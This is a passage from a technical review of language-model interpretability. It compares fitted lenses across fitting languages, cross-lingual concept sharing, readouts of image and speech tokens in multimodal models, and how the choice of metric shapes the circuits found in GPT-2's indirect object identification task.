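Using a fitted lens also requires choosing the text to fit it on. Gurnee et al. applied one such lens, the Jacobian lens, to a Chinese prompt, saw English tokens, and took them as evidence that the intermediate computation happens in English. He et al. tested how much such readings depend on the fitting text, a dependence they call corpus conditionality.

For Ministral-3-8B, they fitted two Jacobian lenses on English web text and two on Chinese, each with its own set of 100 passages. They then applied all four to the same hidden states from 80 prompts and counted how often two lenses ranked different tokens first:

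| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The same-language control comparisons show that 100 passages were enough to produce a fairly stable top token, so sampling noise can't explain the disagreement between English and Chinese.

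Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results: its English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts. English and German lenses disagreed on 29–80%, although the two languages share an alphabet. The researchers excluded words that look alike in both languages. Using 300 passages per lens instead of 100 made little difference to these rates.

One Chinese prompt reads, in translation, "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the lens fitted on English ranks "London" first and the lens fitted on Chinese ranks 伦敦 first, although both are applied to the same hidden state. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the English-fitted lens gave mostly Latin script across the four layers and the Chinese-fitted lens gave mostly Chinese. This split was less common with 300 passages, and it didn't occur for digits or for names that both languages write the same way.

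A likely reason is that the later layers help produce English words in English text and Chinese words in Chinese text. The average Jacobian for each language could therefore favour words in that language, whatever state the researcher later uses it to read.

This seriously weakens any inference from the language of a fitted lens's tokens to the language of the computation. It does not directly affect Wendler and colleagues' finding, because the logit lens is not fitted to any text. The corpus is also not the only influence on a fitted lens. He and colleagues found that a Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens similar to the tuned lens disagreed on 49–92% of prompts even when both were fitted to the same English text.

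### What London and 伦敦 have in common

If two lenses return translations of the same word, comparing tokens exaggerates their disagreement. He and colleagues' method, Sparse Readout Prism, compares parts of the tokens' output vectors instead. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each row of $W_U$ from a limited number of shared directions, or features:

$$u_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\, d_i + r_v.$$

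Here $\mu$ is the average row, $d_i$ is a feature, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of that feature in token $v$'s row, and $r_v$ is whatever the features fail to capture. In the comparisons between lenses, a row could use at most 128 features for Qwen and 256 for Ministral. If $\tilde h$ is the vector that a lens passes to $W_U$, the token's score splits in the same way:

$$\langle u_v, \tilde h\rangle = \langle \mu, \tilde h\rangle + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,\langle d_i, \tilde h\rangle + \langle r_v, \tilde h\rangle.$$

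Suppose the row for "London" contains 2 units of a feature for the city and 1 of a feature for English, and the row for 伦敦 contains 2 units of the same city feature and 1 of a feature for Chinese. The other terms are zero.

| Fitting language | City, English and Chinese features in $\tilde h$ | Score of "London" | Score of 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3, 1, 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Chinese | 3, 0, 1 | 6 | 7 |

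The lenses disagree about the top token, but in both cases the city feature supplies 6 of its 7 points. Something similar happened with the real prompt, where a single feature made the largest contribution to both "London" and 伦敦. He and colleagues call this the dominant feature. The table gives the share of cases in which the English and Chinese lenses had the same one:

| Model | All prompts, from the earliest layer to the latest | Only cases with different top tokens |
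|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26%, 70%, 75%, 70% | 44% |
| Ministral-3-8B, first pair | 44%, 78%, 76%, 66% | 60–61% (both pairs) |
| Ministral-3-8B, second pair | 45%, 76%, 76%, 69% | 60–61% (both pairs) |

The last column is the fairer measure of what different words have in common. The figures for all prompts include cases in which both lenses chose the same token, and in those cases the lenses are much more likely to have the same dominant feature. So the London pattern is common, but on Qwen it occurs in fewer than half of the cases where it could.

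The overlap goes beyond one feature. In the Qwen cases with different top tokens, the full lists of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, or 0.44 without the dominant features. Lists for different concepts from the same kind of task had a similarity below 0.10, so the overlap doesn't come only from broad features such as "this is a city". But on Ministral, two lenses fitted on the same language had a similarity of 0.98–0.99, compared with about 0.70 for English and Chinese lenses over all prompts. The fitting language therefore affects how much the features contribute as well as which translation ranks first.

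The features also depend on the dictionary size, sparsity limit and random seed, and changing any of these can divide the same score differently. The researchers used English passages to decide which rows and logits the autoencoder should reproduce most accurately, which might make it less reliable for Chinese tokens. When they replaced $W_U$ with the rebuilt rows, the top token stayed the same on about 85–90% of test states for dictionaries like these. Because the features come from $W_U$, they describe how tokens share output directions and can't show that the model uses a shared concept in its earlier computation.

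### Are the concepts shared?

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model maps different languages, as well as code and other kinds of data, into one shared space. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain integrates meaning from the separate senses. The hypothesis predicts that translations should have similar hidden states, and that a lens should decode those states into the language that dominated training.

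To test the first, they compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations. In Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese model Baichuan-2 and the multilingual BLOOM, a sentence and its translation had more similar representations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers.

For the second, they estimated how strongly each token indicates each language and applied the logit lens to Wikipedia sentences. The Llama models leaned towards English in their middle layers even on Chinese text, while Baichuan-2 leaned towards Chinese even on English text. BLOOM had no clear leading language, and its top tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations of the same sentence still had similar hidden states in BLOOM, so a model can evidently share representations across languages without the lens decoding them to English or any other single language.

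Similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses what its languages share, but Dumas and colleagues tested this with activation patching. In one run, Llama-2-7B translated "book" from German to Italian, and in another it translated "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
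|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

Copying a state from layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept. This suggests that the language reaches the last position before the concept does.

In a second experiment, they averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts in several languages and replaced the states for the French word for "lemon" with that average. When they made the replacement early enough, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, and averaging over languages improved its translations. If each language had its own incompatible version of the concept, the average should have been a useless mixture. The same approach worked in six other models, including Aya-23 and Gemma 2. They could also have a model write a definition of an averaged concept.

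Other interventions support the same conclusion. Schut and colleagues took the same question about a capital city in two languages and mixed the hidden states from the two versions. The models' accuracy stayed between their accuracies in each language. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text towards positive or negative sentiment using the difference between the representations of the English words "Good" and "Bad". This worked about as well as using words from the text's own language. They also added differences between English number words while a model was completing sums such as "4=1+". When they changed the next number from 3 to 2, the model could still make the sum correct by writing "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strengths, it made such repairs in over 90% of cases.

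The case for shared concepts is therefore strong, at least for common words, simple facts and sentiment in languages the models handle reasonably well. But Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors for the same topic also contained a part specific to the language they came from.

### Latin letters without English

A lens can also show Latin letters that don't spell an English word. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026, *The Latin Substrate*) asked Llama-2-13B to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The middle and upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va", which approximate the word's sound, *kaduva*. Someone who classified tokens by script alone could easily mistake these for English. Newer tokenizers often split Devanagari into bytes, which would make these intermediate steps much harder to see.

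They then tested script with interventions. They took Hindi and Arabic sentences written in both their usual scripts and Latin letters, and computed the average difference between the two versions' hidden states at each layer. Adding this vector to a model's hidden states could switch the script of its answers while largely preserving their meaning. The same vector usually turned Greek, Thai and Russian output into Latin letters. Subtracting it sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script, so the vector seems to separate Latin from non-Latin writing in general.

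In Llama-3.1-8B, copying the outputs of five attention heads throughout generation switched Hindi from Latin letters to Devanagari every time. No small group of heads stood out for the switch from Devanagari to Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is a privileged base from which models route text into other scripts. The interventions are good evidence that a model can change script separately from language and meaning. The Latin base is more speculative, because Latin script might just be the default when nothing in the model promotes another one.

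### Does the computation run in English?

The averaging experiment can't show whether multilingual models think in English. If Llama-2 first translated the German, Italian and French words for "book" into English, the three states would still be similar, and their average would work just as well. Shared concepts are compatible with a language-neutral space, a space biased towards English, and internal translation into English.

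Schut and colleagues' strongest evidence that models think in English comes from steering. When they steered a model to write about a topic in another language, vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in that language. They infer that models choose topic-related words in English. But a model trained mostly on English may form cleaner representations of English sentences, which would give researchers a better vector for a concept shared across languages. Wu and colleagues found that English vectors worked about as well as vectors from the other language, which suggests that any advantage depends on the task.

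Zhong and colleagues give a case in which English-heavy training affects an answer. When they asked Llama-2, in Japanese, for the official language of "our country", it answered "English", while the two Japanese models answered "Japanese". This bias in what the model assumes about the speaker could come from training on far more text about English-speaking countries, even if the model never translates the question into English internally.

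A more detailed test comes from Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run. To separate language from content, they also used states from a different sentence, the average over many sentences, and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful prompts. The effects began at these layers:

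| Effect of the copied state | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the sentence carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Gemma, copying a state from the wrong sentence at layer 16 switched the output to English just as well as copying one from the right sentence. The right sentence had a clear advantage only from layer 17. On a reading test, accuracy with the matching state rose from 22% when it was copied at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with states from other questions stayed near the 25% expected by chance. Language and content therefore had separate effects, one layer apart. In Llama, the changes were more gradual.

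Qian and Scherrer interpret the early effect as an English default that appears before the content. This goes somewhat beyond their experiment, because when the output switched to English, the copied state came from a prompt that asked for English and may have carried that request instead of a default. Prompts asking for other widely used languages in Latin script also took effect early, and Dumas and colleagues could switch Llama-2's output to Italian from layer 12. It would be evidence for a default if a state copied from a prompt asking for another language, such as Norwegian, made the model write English.

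The late switch between related languages is uncertain too. Even at the most effective layer, copying a state changed Norwegian to Swedish in only 12% of cases and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. The researchers changed one position at one layer, so later layers could still retrieve the requested language from the rest of the prompt. The order in which the concept and the language appear may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite work on factual questions that found the opposite order.

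The switch to English also depended on the readout. Qian and Scherrer used sparse autoencoders to find a few features in Gemma that seemed specific to each language. When they added and removed these features, at most 5% of outputs were in English. Copying the full state or adding the average difference switched 76–97% of outputs to English. Someone who tested only the features could have concluded that these layers did not control the output language.

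If a language signal and a concept reach the hidden state separately, English words could appear in the middle layers without a translation step. The logit lens would return "flower" if the hidden state combined the concept of a flower with a signal that leaned towards English, and the model would produce 花 if the language signal later changed. This explanation fits Wendler and colleagues' concept space better than it fits a model that translates everything into English and back. Still, the patching experiments don't rule out that a model sometimes uses an English word as an intermediate step.

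To test whether a model translates through English words, researchers could find the part of its activations that distinguishes the English word from the concept shared across languages, then erase only that part from the middle layers during a French-to-Chinese translation. If the model relies on the word "flower", it should have trouble producing 花. If it relies on the concept, "flower" should disappear from the lens's list while the translation stays correct.

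## Image patches inside a language model

Each text token, in any language, has a row in the language model's embedding matrix. Images have no such tokens, so a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually connects a separate image network to an ordinary language model. The language model then receives vectors that match no entry in its vocabulary. Researchers have reported that from 2% to 86% of these vectors are readable as words, depending largely on how they read the vectors and what they counted as a match.

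### From pixels to vectors

The image network, called a vision encoder, cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. One common version of CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into 576 patches. A projection layer then maps each encoder vector $v_i$ to a vector $p_i$ of the size that the language model expects. The model receives the projected patches followed by the embeddings of the text tokens:

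$$p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i), \qquad x = [p_1, \ldots, p_n,\ e_1, \ldots, e_m].$$

In the simplest recipe, developers train only the projection and leave the other two networks as they are. They use images with captions, and the loss counts only the caption's tokens $y_t$:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}).$$

This loss doesn't require the patch vector $p_i$ to resemble a row of the embedding matrix, only to be useful to the text tokens that attend to it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, point out that the loss also doesn't reward preserving a patch's content as it passes through the layers. Patch vectors can look very different from text vectors. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, found that they were often 10 to 100 times as long.

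### Three readouts of the same patch

Krojer and colleagues compared three ways of turning a patch's hidden state $h$ into words:

| Readout | Best match |
|---|---|
| Nearest input embedding | the token $v$ with the highest $\cos(e_v, h)$ |
| Logit lens | the token $v$ with the highest $\langle u_v, \mathrm{norm}(h)\rangle$ |
| LatentLens | the word in context with the highest $\cos(r_{s,t}^{(k)}, h)$ |

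LatentLens, introduced in February 2026, compares a patch's hidden state with the states $r_{s,t}^{(k)}$ that the same language model produces at layer $k$ for token $t$ of sentence $s$ in ordinary text. The researchers ran each model on nearly three million short image descriptions and stored up to 20 states per vocabulary entry at each of eight layers. A patch that shows a clock might match the state for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from any stored layer, whatever layer the patch's state comes from.

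They trained projections for nine models, combining three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2-7B) with three image encoders. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. They also tested six existing vision-language models.

GPT-5 judged the results. It received the image, with a red box around the patch and its immediate neighbours, and the top five words from one readout. It counted the patch as interpretable if at least one word named something in the box, was conceptually related to it, or named something elsewhere in the image. GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on 84.4% of the 1,020 cases they also judged.

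| Readout | Interpretable patches by layer, nine trained models | Average, all 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input embedding | 34–62% with OLMo, 20–50% with Llama 3 and under 20% with Qwen2, across the layers | 32% |
| Logit lens | under 25% in early layers; much higher in late layers for six models, reaching 60–80% with OLMo | 24% |
| LatentLens | mostly 60–85% at every layer, with a drop to about 53% at the last layer in some OLMo models | 68% |

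The comparison slightly favours LatentLens, because GPT-5 received whole words from LatentLens but single tokens, often word fragments, from the other two methods. LatentLens also draws its words from descriptions of images, which might make any match seem relevant. That can't explain most of the 68%, though, because only 12% of patches passed when Krojer and colleagues tested a projection that had barely begun training.

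### Why two readouts miss what the third finds

The input table contains each token's vector before the model has processed any context, but patch vectors enter the model looking more like text vectors that have already passed through several layers. LatentLens found that the closest text matches for patches at the input came mostly from middle layers, such as 8 or 16, which Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. This fits the semantic hub hypothesis that models represent different kinds of data in one shared space.

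In the models whose language network stayed frozen, patches also changed little as they passed through the layers. Their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while that of text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The length of the patch vectors helps explain this. Each part of a layer normalises the hidden state before using it, so the size of the update doesn't grow with the length of the state. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 1 by 45 degrees, but it turns a state of length 100 by only about half a degree. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the patch vectors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses CLIP, to 1% of their length. The early layers then changed them much as they change text, but the model understood images less well.

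The logit lens fails for another reason. It estimates the next token, but ordinary training gives the model no next token to predict at most patch positions. When an image contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" or "potato". Both could reasonably follow "couch", but neither names what is in the patch. The tuned lens doesn't solve this, because it learns to imitate the model's final output at the same positions. In four of the trained models, the tuned lens made 6–25% of patches interpretable, compared with 62–77% for LatentLens. It beat the logit lens in only one of the four.

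LatentLens can also make patches look meaningless. In three of the existing models, its score dropped sharply at some layers. A few text states were the closest match for most patches, whatever the image showed. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to these hubs, the same problem that puts untrained tokens into many nearest-neighbour lists. They then standardised each coordinate separately for patches and text, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After that, the share of interpretable patches stayed at roughly 50–80% in every layer, although two of these models had averaged only 33–35% before. The models' hidden states were the same, so the low scores came from the coordinates used to compute the cosines.

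### Sink, dead and alive patches

A word decoded from a late layer could come from the encoder or from the language model's own processing. To separate the two, Fan and colleagues read patches at the input, before any layer of the language model has changed them. Their method, EmbedLens, is the nearest-input-embedding readout under another name. They also grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's patch vectors by cosine similarity and found three kinds:

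- **Sink patches** have almost the same vector in every image. Some have unusually long vectors inside CLIP, and others attract a lot of attention in the language model. The nearest tokens to the two kinds are "igh" and "jav".
- **Dead patches**, about 30% of the total, are also nearly identical across images, but they attract little attention.
- **Alive patches**, about 60%, vary with the image and lie closer to the embeddings of text.

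The researchers then removed patches before they reached the language model:

| Patches removed | Average score on four groups of tasks | Score for locating objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 |
| All sink patches | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| All dead patches | 53.7 | 57.7 |
| The same number of patches as the dead group, chosen at random from the rest | 50.1 | 48.5 |

The last row is an important control because it provides evidence against the explanation that LLaVA has more patches than it needs and any 30% would give the same result. Together with the near-identical vectors, these results are good evidence that the dead patches contribute nothing useful about the image.

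Even the useful patches rarely matched the name of an object. Only about 2% of patches inside an object's bounding box had the object's annotated name among their nearest tokens at the input, rising to about 10% after layer 7. EmbedLens can't show whether the language model adds meaning in those layers or converts information that the encoder supplied into a form closer to the input table.

Another experiment suggests that processing patches in the early layers isn't essential. Fan and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA in which patches entered at layer 4, 5 or 6. These versions averaged 52.9–53.3, slightly above the original's 52.7. Entering at layer 10 lowered the average to 51.3. These results fit the Mid-Layer Leap, and they come from changing the model rather than comparing vectors.

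The encoder can also pack several facts into one patch. In a test with objects shrunk to fit a single patch, LLaVA recognised six objects and gave both the colour and the number correctly for five of them. With written text, it could read "Jack" from one patch but did much worse on strings such as "gb" that its tokenizer splits in two. The model has to write its answer in tokens, even though the image never passes through the tokenizer. The test used just 70 images, so these results are only suggestive.

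### How 2% and 68% can both be right

Fan and colleagues used a stricter test than Krojer and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Fan and colleagues required EmbedLens to return an object's annotated name, while Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge, and it accepted any related word. If a patch shows a dog's ear, "fur" or "brown" would pass the GPT-5 test but fail the label test.

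Both studies included LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their results can be used to estimate how much each choice matters. With the nearest input embedding as the readout, the label test gave 2–10%, while GPT-5 typically accepted 11–35% of patches in the existing models. With LatentLens, GPT-5 accepted 55–62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Changing the test and changing the readout each raised the percentage substantially, but these comparisons are approximate because the studies sampled different patches and images.

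Whether dead patches appear depends on the model. Fan and colleagues found the same clusters in the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The claim in their abstract that visual tokens "consistently partition" into the three groups should be limited to LLaVA-1.5. CLIP is a likely cause of the clusters because the dead patches are already distinct in its late layers.

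In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of alive patches is close to the share that LatentLens makes interpretable, but neither study tested whether they are the same patches. Applying LatentLens to the dead patches would help test this. It should return nearly the same words for every image. If those words still passed the GPT-5 check, perhaps because "background" suits many patches, the 55–62% counted as interpretable would include patches with no information about the particular image.

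### Replacing the projection or the encoder

Krojer and colleagues also retrained the projection between CLIP and OLMo under different conditions. The original version made 72.3% of patches interpretable with LatentLens. The last column gives the average number of top-five tokens that a patch kept from the original version:

| Change | Interpretable patches | Tokens kept, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
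| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| One linear map instead of a three-layer network | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Captions of one sentence | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained only to answer whether an object is at the top or bottom | 38.1% | 0.0 |

Patches still tend to lie near related words under most of these changes, but the particular words change more. Changing only the seed replaces half of them, though usually with similar ones. The general claim is therefore safer than a claim about exactly which word a patch represents.

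The last row shows that connecting an encoder to a language model isn't enough to make patches readable. Training on captions matters, since a simple question about position produces quite different vectors. The 38.1% also shows how lenient the judge is, because the words that passed were mostly a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

Changing the encoder affected the share of interpretable patches less than one might expect. DINOv2 learned without text, yet when Krojer and colleagues connected it to Llama 3, LatentLens made 77.4% of its patches interpretable, compared with 62.3% for SigLIP. The DINOv2 models still wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 against 6.8 for the other two encoders, so interpretable patches don't guarantee good captions. The encoder also affected which words LatentLens returned. For images of written text, it could return the exact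 words from CLIP's patches, but it returned generic words such as "screenshot" from DINOv2's.

### Readable information that doesn't reach the answer

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether models use what LatentLens finds. They tried blanking out interpretable and uninterpretable patches but considered the results too preliminary to report. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Encoded but Unused* by examining models' mistakes. If a model says that a red traffic light is green, its hidden states may not encode that the light is red, or the model may have failed to use that information even though it was encoded.

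They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens but ignores its top tokens. For each patch $i$ inside the object's box, it calculates how many of the competing answers $C$ rank below the correct one:

$$s_\ell(i) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(i,c) > \mathrm{rank}_\ell(i,\text{red})\big].$$

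If "red" ranks 4,000th in the vocabulary and every other colour ranks lower, the score is 1, even if the top five tokens are nonsense. VELens averages the scores over the object's patches and combines the layers with logistic regression. For colour, it scored 0.97 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The logit lens can therefore be informative about patches when a researcher uses it to choose between a few relevant words.

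This also casts doubt on an explanation by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki. They used the logit lens to map how probable a word such as "cat" was at each patch, and found that the maps often failed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suggest that image information drifts from the patches into the text tokens. But the patches come before the question and attention draws only on earlier positions, so the text can copy information from the patches without changing their states. VELens could also recover colours from the same model. The information may still be in the patches, in a form that doesn't give the right word a high probability.

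Their remedy was to add a loss that makes patches readable in this way. For a cat in the set of patches $I$, with $O$ the patches outside its box, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\log P(\text{cat} \mid h_i)\; -\; \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\log\big(1 - P(\text{cat} \mid h_i)\big).$$

Fine-tuning with this loss produced much sharper maps and made the models better at locating objects. Clear maps from such a model reflect its training, so they aren't evidence that ordinary vision-language models store objects this way.

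In Veikherman and colleagues' test, the probes detected both the object and the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object in each image:

$$P(\text{encoded} \mid \text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{nothing detected} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{nothing detected after noise} \mid \text{error})}.$$

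For example, if the probes detected nothing in 16% of errors before the noise and in 70% of them after it, at most 16/70, or 23%, of the errors could lack the information, so at least 77% must contain it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The bound assumes that the probes fail at least as often when the information is truly absent as they do after noise is added. Typical colours could break this assumption. A hidden state that represents a banana might lead a probe to rank "yellow" above the other colours even if the state contains nothing about this banana's colour. Noise can hide the banana as well as its colour, so it may remove this shortcut and make the bound too high. Testing objects with unusual colours would help.

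The researchers also increased the model's attention from text tokens to the object's patches, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before normalisation. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had detected the information, compared with 12% of other errors, and made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong. The difference supports the distinction between missing and unused information. But about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained, and for those the probes are the only evidence that the model had the information.

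One of Fan and colleagues' examples shows how a model can use the wrong patches. They asked about the colour of a digit on a coloured background, and the model answered "green". Recolouring the digit blue didn't change the answer, but recolouring the background did.

### Speech encoders

Some speech models also use an encoder and a projection. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) read the projected vectors of three such models by subtracting the average embedding and then finding the nearest input embeddings. For SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the nearest tokens often gave a word's meaning or translation, mostly in English. For Phi-4-Multimodal, which has a different encoder, they more often imitated the word's sound, such as "aris" and "ari" for the French *mari* ("husband").

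The researchers suggest that this is because OpenAI trained Whisper to translate speech into English as well as transcribe it, whereas Microsoft trained Phi-4's encoder only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their projections and language models. A fairer test would connect both encoders to the same language model, as Krojer and colleagues did for images. The method also gives some models more chances of a match, since Qwen2-Audio has one vector for every 40 milliseconds of speech and SALMONN has one for every 340 milliseconds. Even so, at most about half the words had any recognisable match, though a different readout may be able to identify the rest.

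Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, compared several readouts of the same hidden states. Their models have no projection. They turn speech into discrete units with their own vocabulary entries, and train on sequences that switch between speech and text. The table shows how often the spoken word appeared among a readout's top ten candidates in at least one layer of a model based on Llama 3.2:

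| Readout | Synthetic prompts | Natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61.9% | 71.7% |
| LatentLens | 68.1% | 40.3% |
| Linear probe | 87.7% | 89.4% |

LatentLens did better than the logit lens on the synthetic prompts but much worse on natural speech, so comparing hidden states with words in context isn't always the better choice. (The readouts also chose from candidate lists of different lengths, which affects how easy it is to reach the top ten.)

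Training on sequences that switch from speech to text may explain why the logit lens works better here than on image patches. At each switch, the model has to predict a text token directly from a speech position. In Sternberg and colleagues' models trained without such switching, the logit lens recovered fewer than 6% of words. But it recovered only 2.7% in a model for which five sixths of the training data mixed speech and text, so switching can't be the whole explanation.

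## Circuits and the score used to find them

A readout can also be a single number. To find which parts of a model carry out a task, researchers score the model's answer, disable one part after another, and keep the parts that affect the score. Those parts and the connections between them form a circuit. A different score or different prompts can produce a different circuit for the same model.

### How GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John

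The best-known circuit explains how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk, a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found it as follows:

1. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, all of them single tokens. They also made versions with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", where no name is the right answer.
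2. As the answer score, they took the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56, and it favoured the right name on 99.3% of prompts.
3. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on the three-name version and measured how far the score fell. They let the change reach only the logits, or only one group of later heads, to separate direct effects from indirect ones.
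4. They kept the heads with large effects, then searched for the earlier heads that fed into them.

The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads use this signal to turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The other four classes include backup name movers, which take over when the usual name movers are missing, and heads that lower the correct name's logit.

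When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the original score. They also predicted that if GPT-2 works by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. With an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

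This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't establish the exact list of heads. Removing all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative heads kept about as much of the score as the full 26-head circuit. The researchers also searched for heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original score.

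### What the score leaves out

Wang and colleagues used single-token words so that the same position would have the same role in every prompt from a template, which they needed for averaging activations. Single tokens also keep the score simple. Both names have the same softmax denominator, so the logit difference equals the difference in log-probability:

$$\log p_{\text{Mary}} - \log p_{\text{John}} = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}.$$

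A name split into several tokens must be scored as a whole word, by adding its tokens' log-probabilities. If two names begin with different tokens, the model predicts their second tokens in different contexts, so the softmax denominators don't cancel when the names are compared, and raw logits aren't enough.

A common shortcut is to score only the first token of an answer, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) does for country names. But if a tokenizer starts both "United States" and "United Kingdom" with ␣United, their first-token logit difference is always zero, so no component can affect it. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) depends even more on the answer tokens. It runs tokens such as "Paris" and "Rome" through the model on their own, then looks for components that write along the difference between the resulting hidden states.

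The logit difference ignores whatever raises both names equally, so the IOI circuit explains how GPT-2 chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. GPT-2 nearly always preferred the right name to the other one, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model got only 79.7% of IOI prompts right, presumably because the right name had to score higher than every other token.

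KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution before and after a change, so it covers both questions, but it has numerical problems. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), rounding some probabilities to zero made the divergence infinite, although the experiments that did use KL led to much the same conclusions. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that numerical errors changed which weak connections passed a threshold but had little effect on the ranking of the strongest.

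Some tasks have many acceptable answers. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the average logit of a set of words for living things with that of a set for non-living things. The paper uses this score rather than one based on probabilities or one based only on the highest-scoring words, partly because the average-logit score was stable across models.

The result also depends on what replaces a head's output. Setting the output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average over the three-name prompts removes the particular name but keeps what those prompts have in common. Resampling replaces it with the head's output from a single altered prompt.

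### How the IOI circuit's quality varied

In 2024, these choices turned out to matter a great deal for the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured its faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{z^{C}_{\text{right}} - z^{C}_{\text{wrong}}}{z^{M}_{\text{right}} - z^{M}_{\text{wrong}}},$$

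where $C$ is the circuit and $M$ is the full model. Starting from a test like the original one, they changed one detail at a time:

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole outputs | much higher, with a median well above 100% |
| Resample instead of averaging | lower |
| Replace activations at every token position | lower |
| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | higher |
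| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | much higher |

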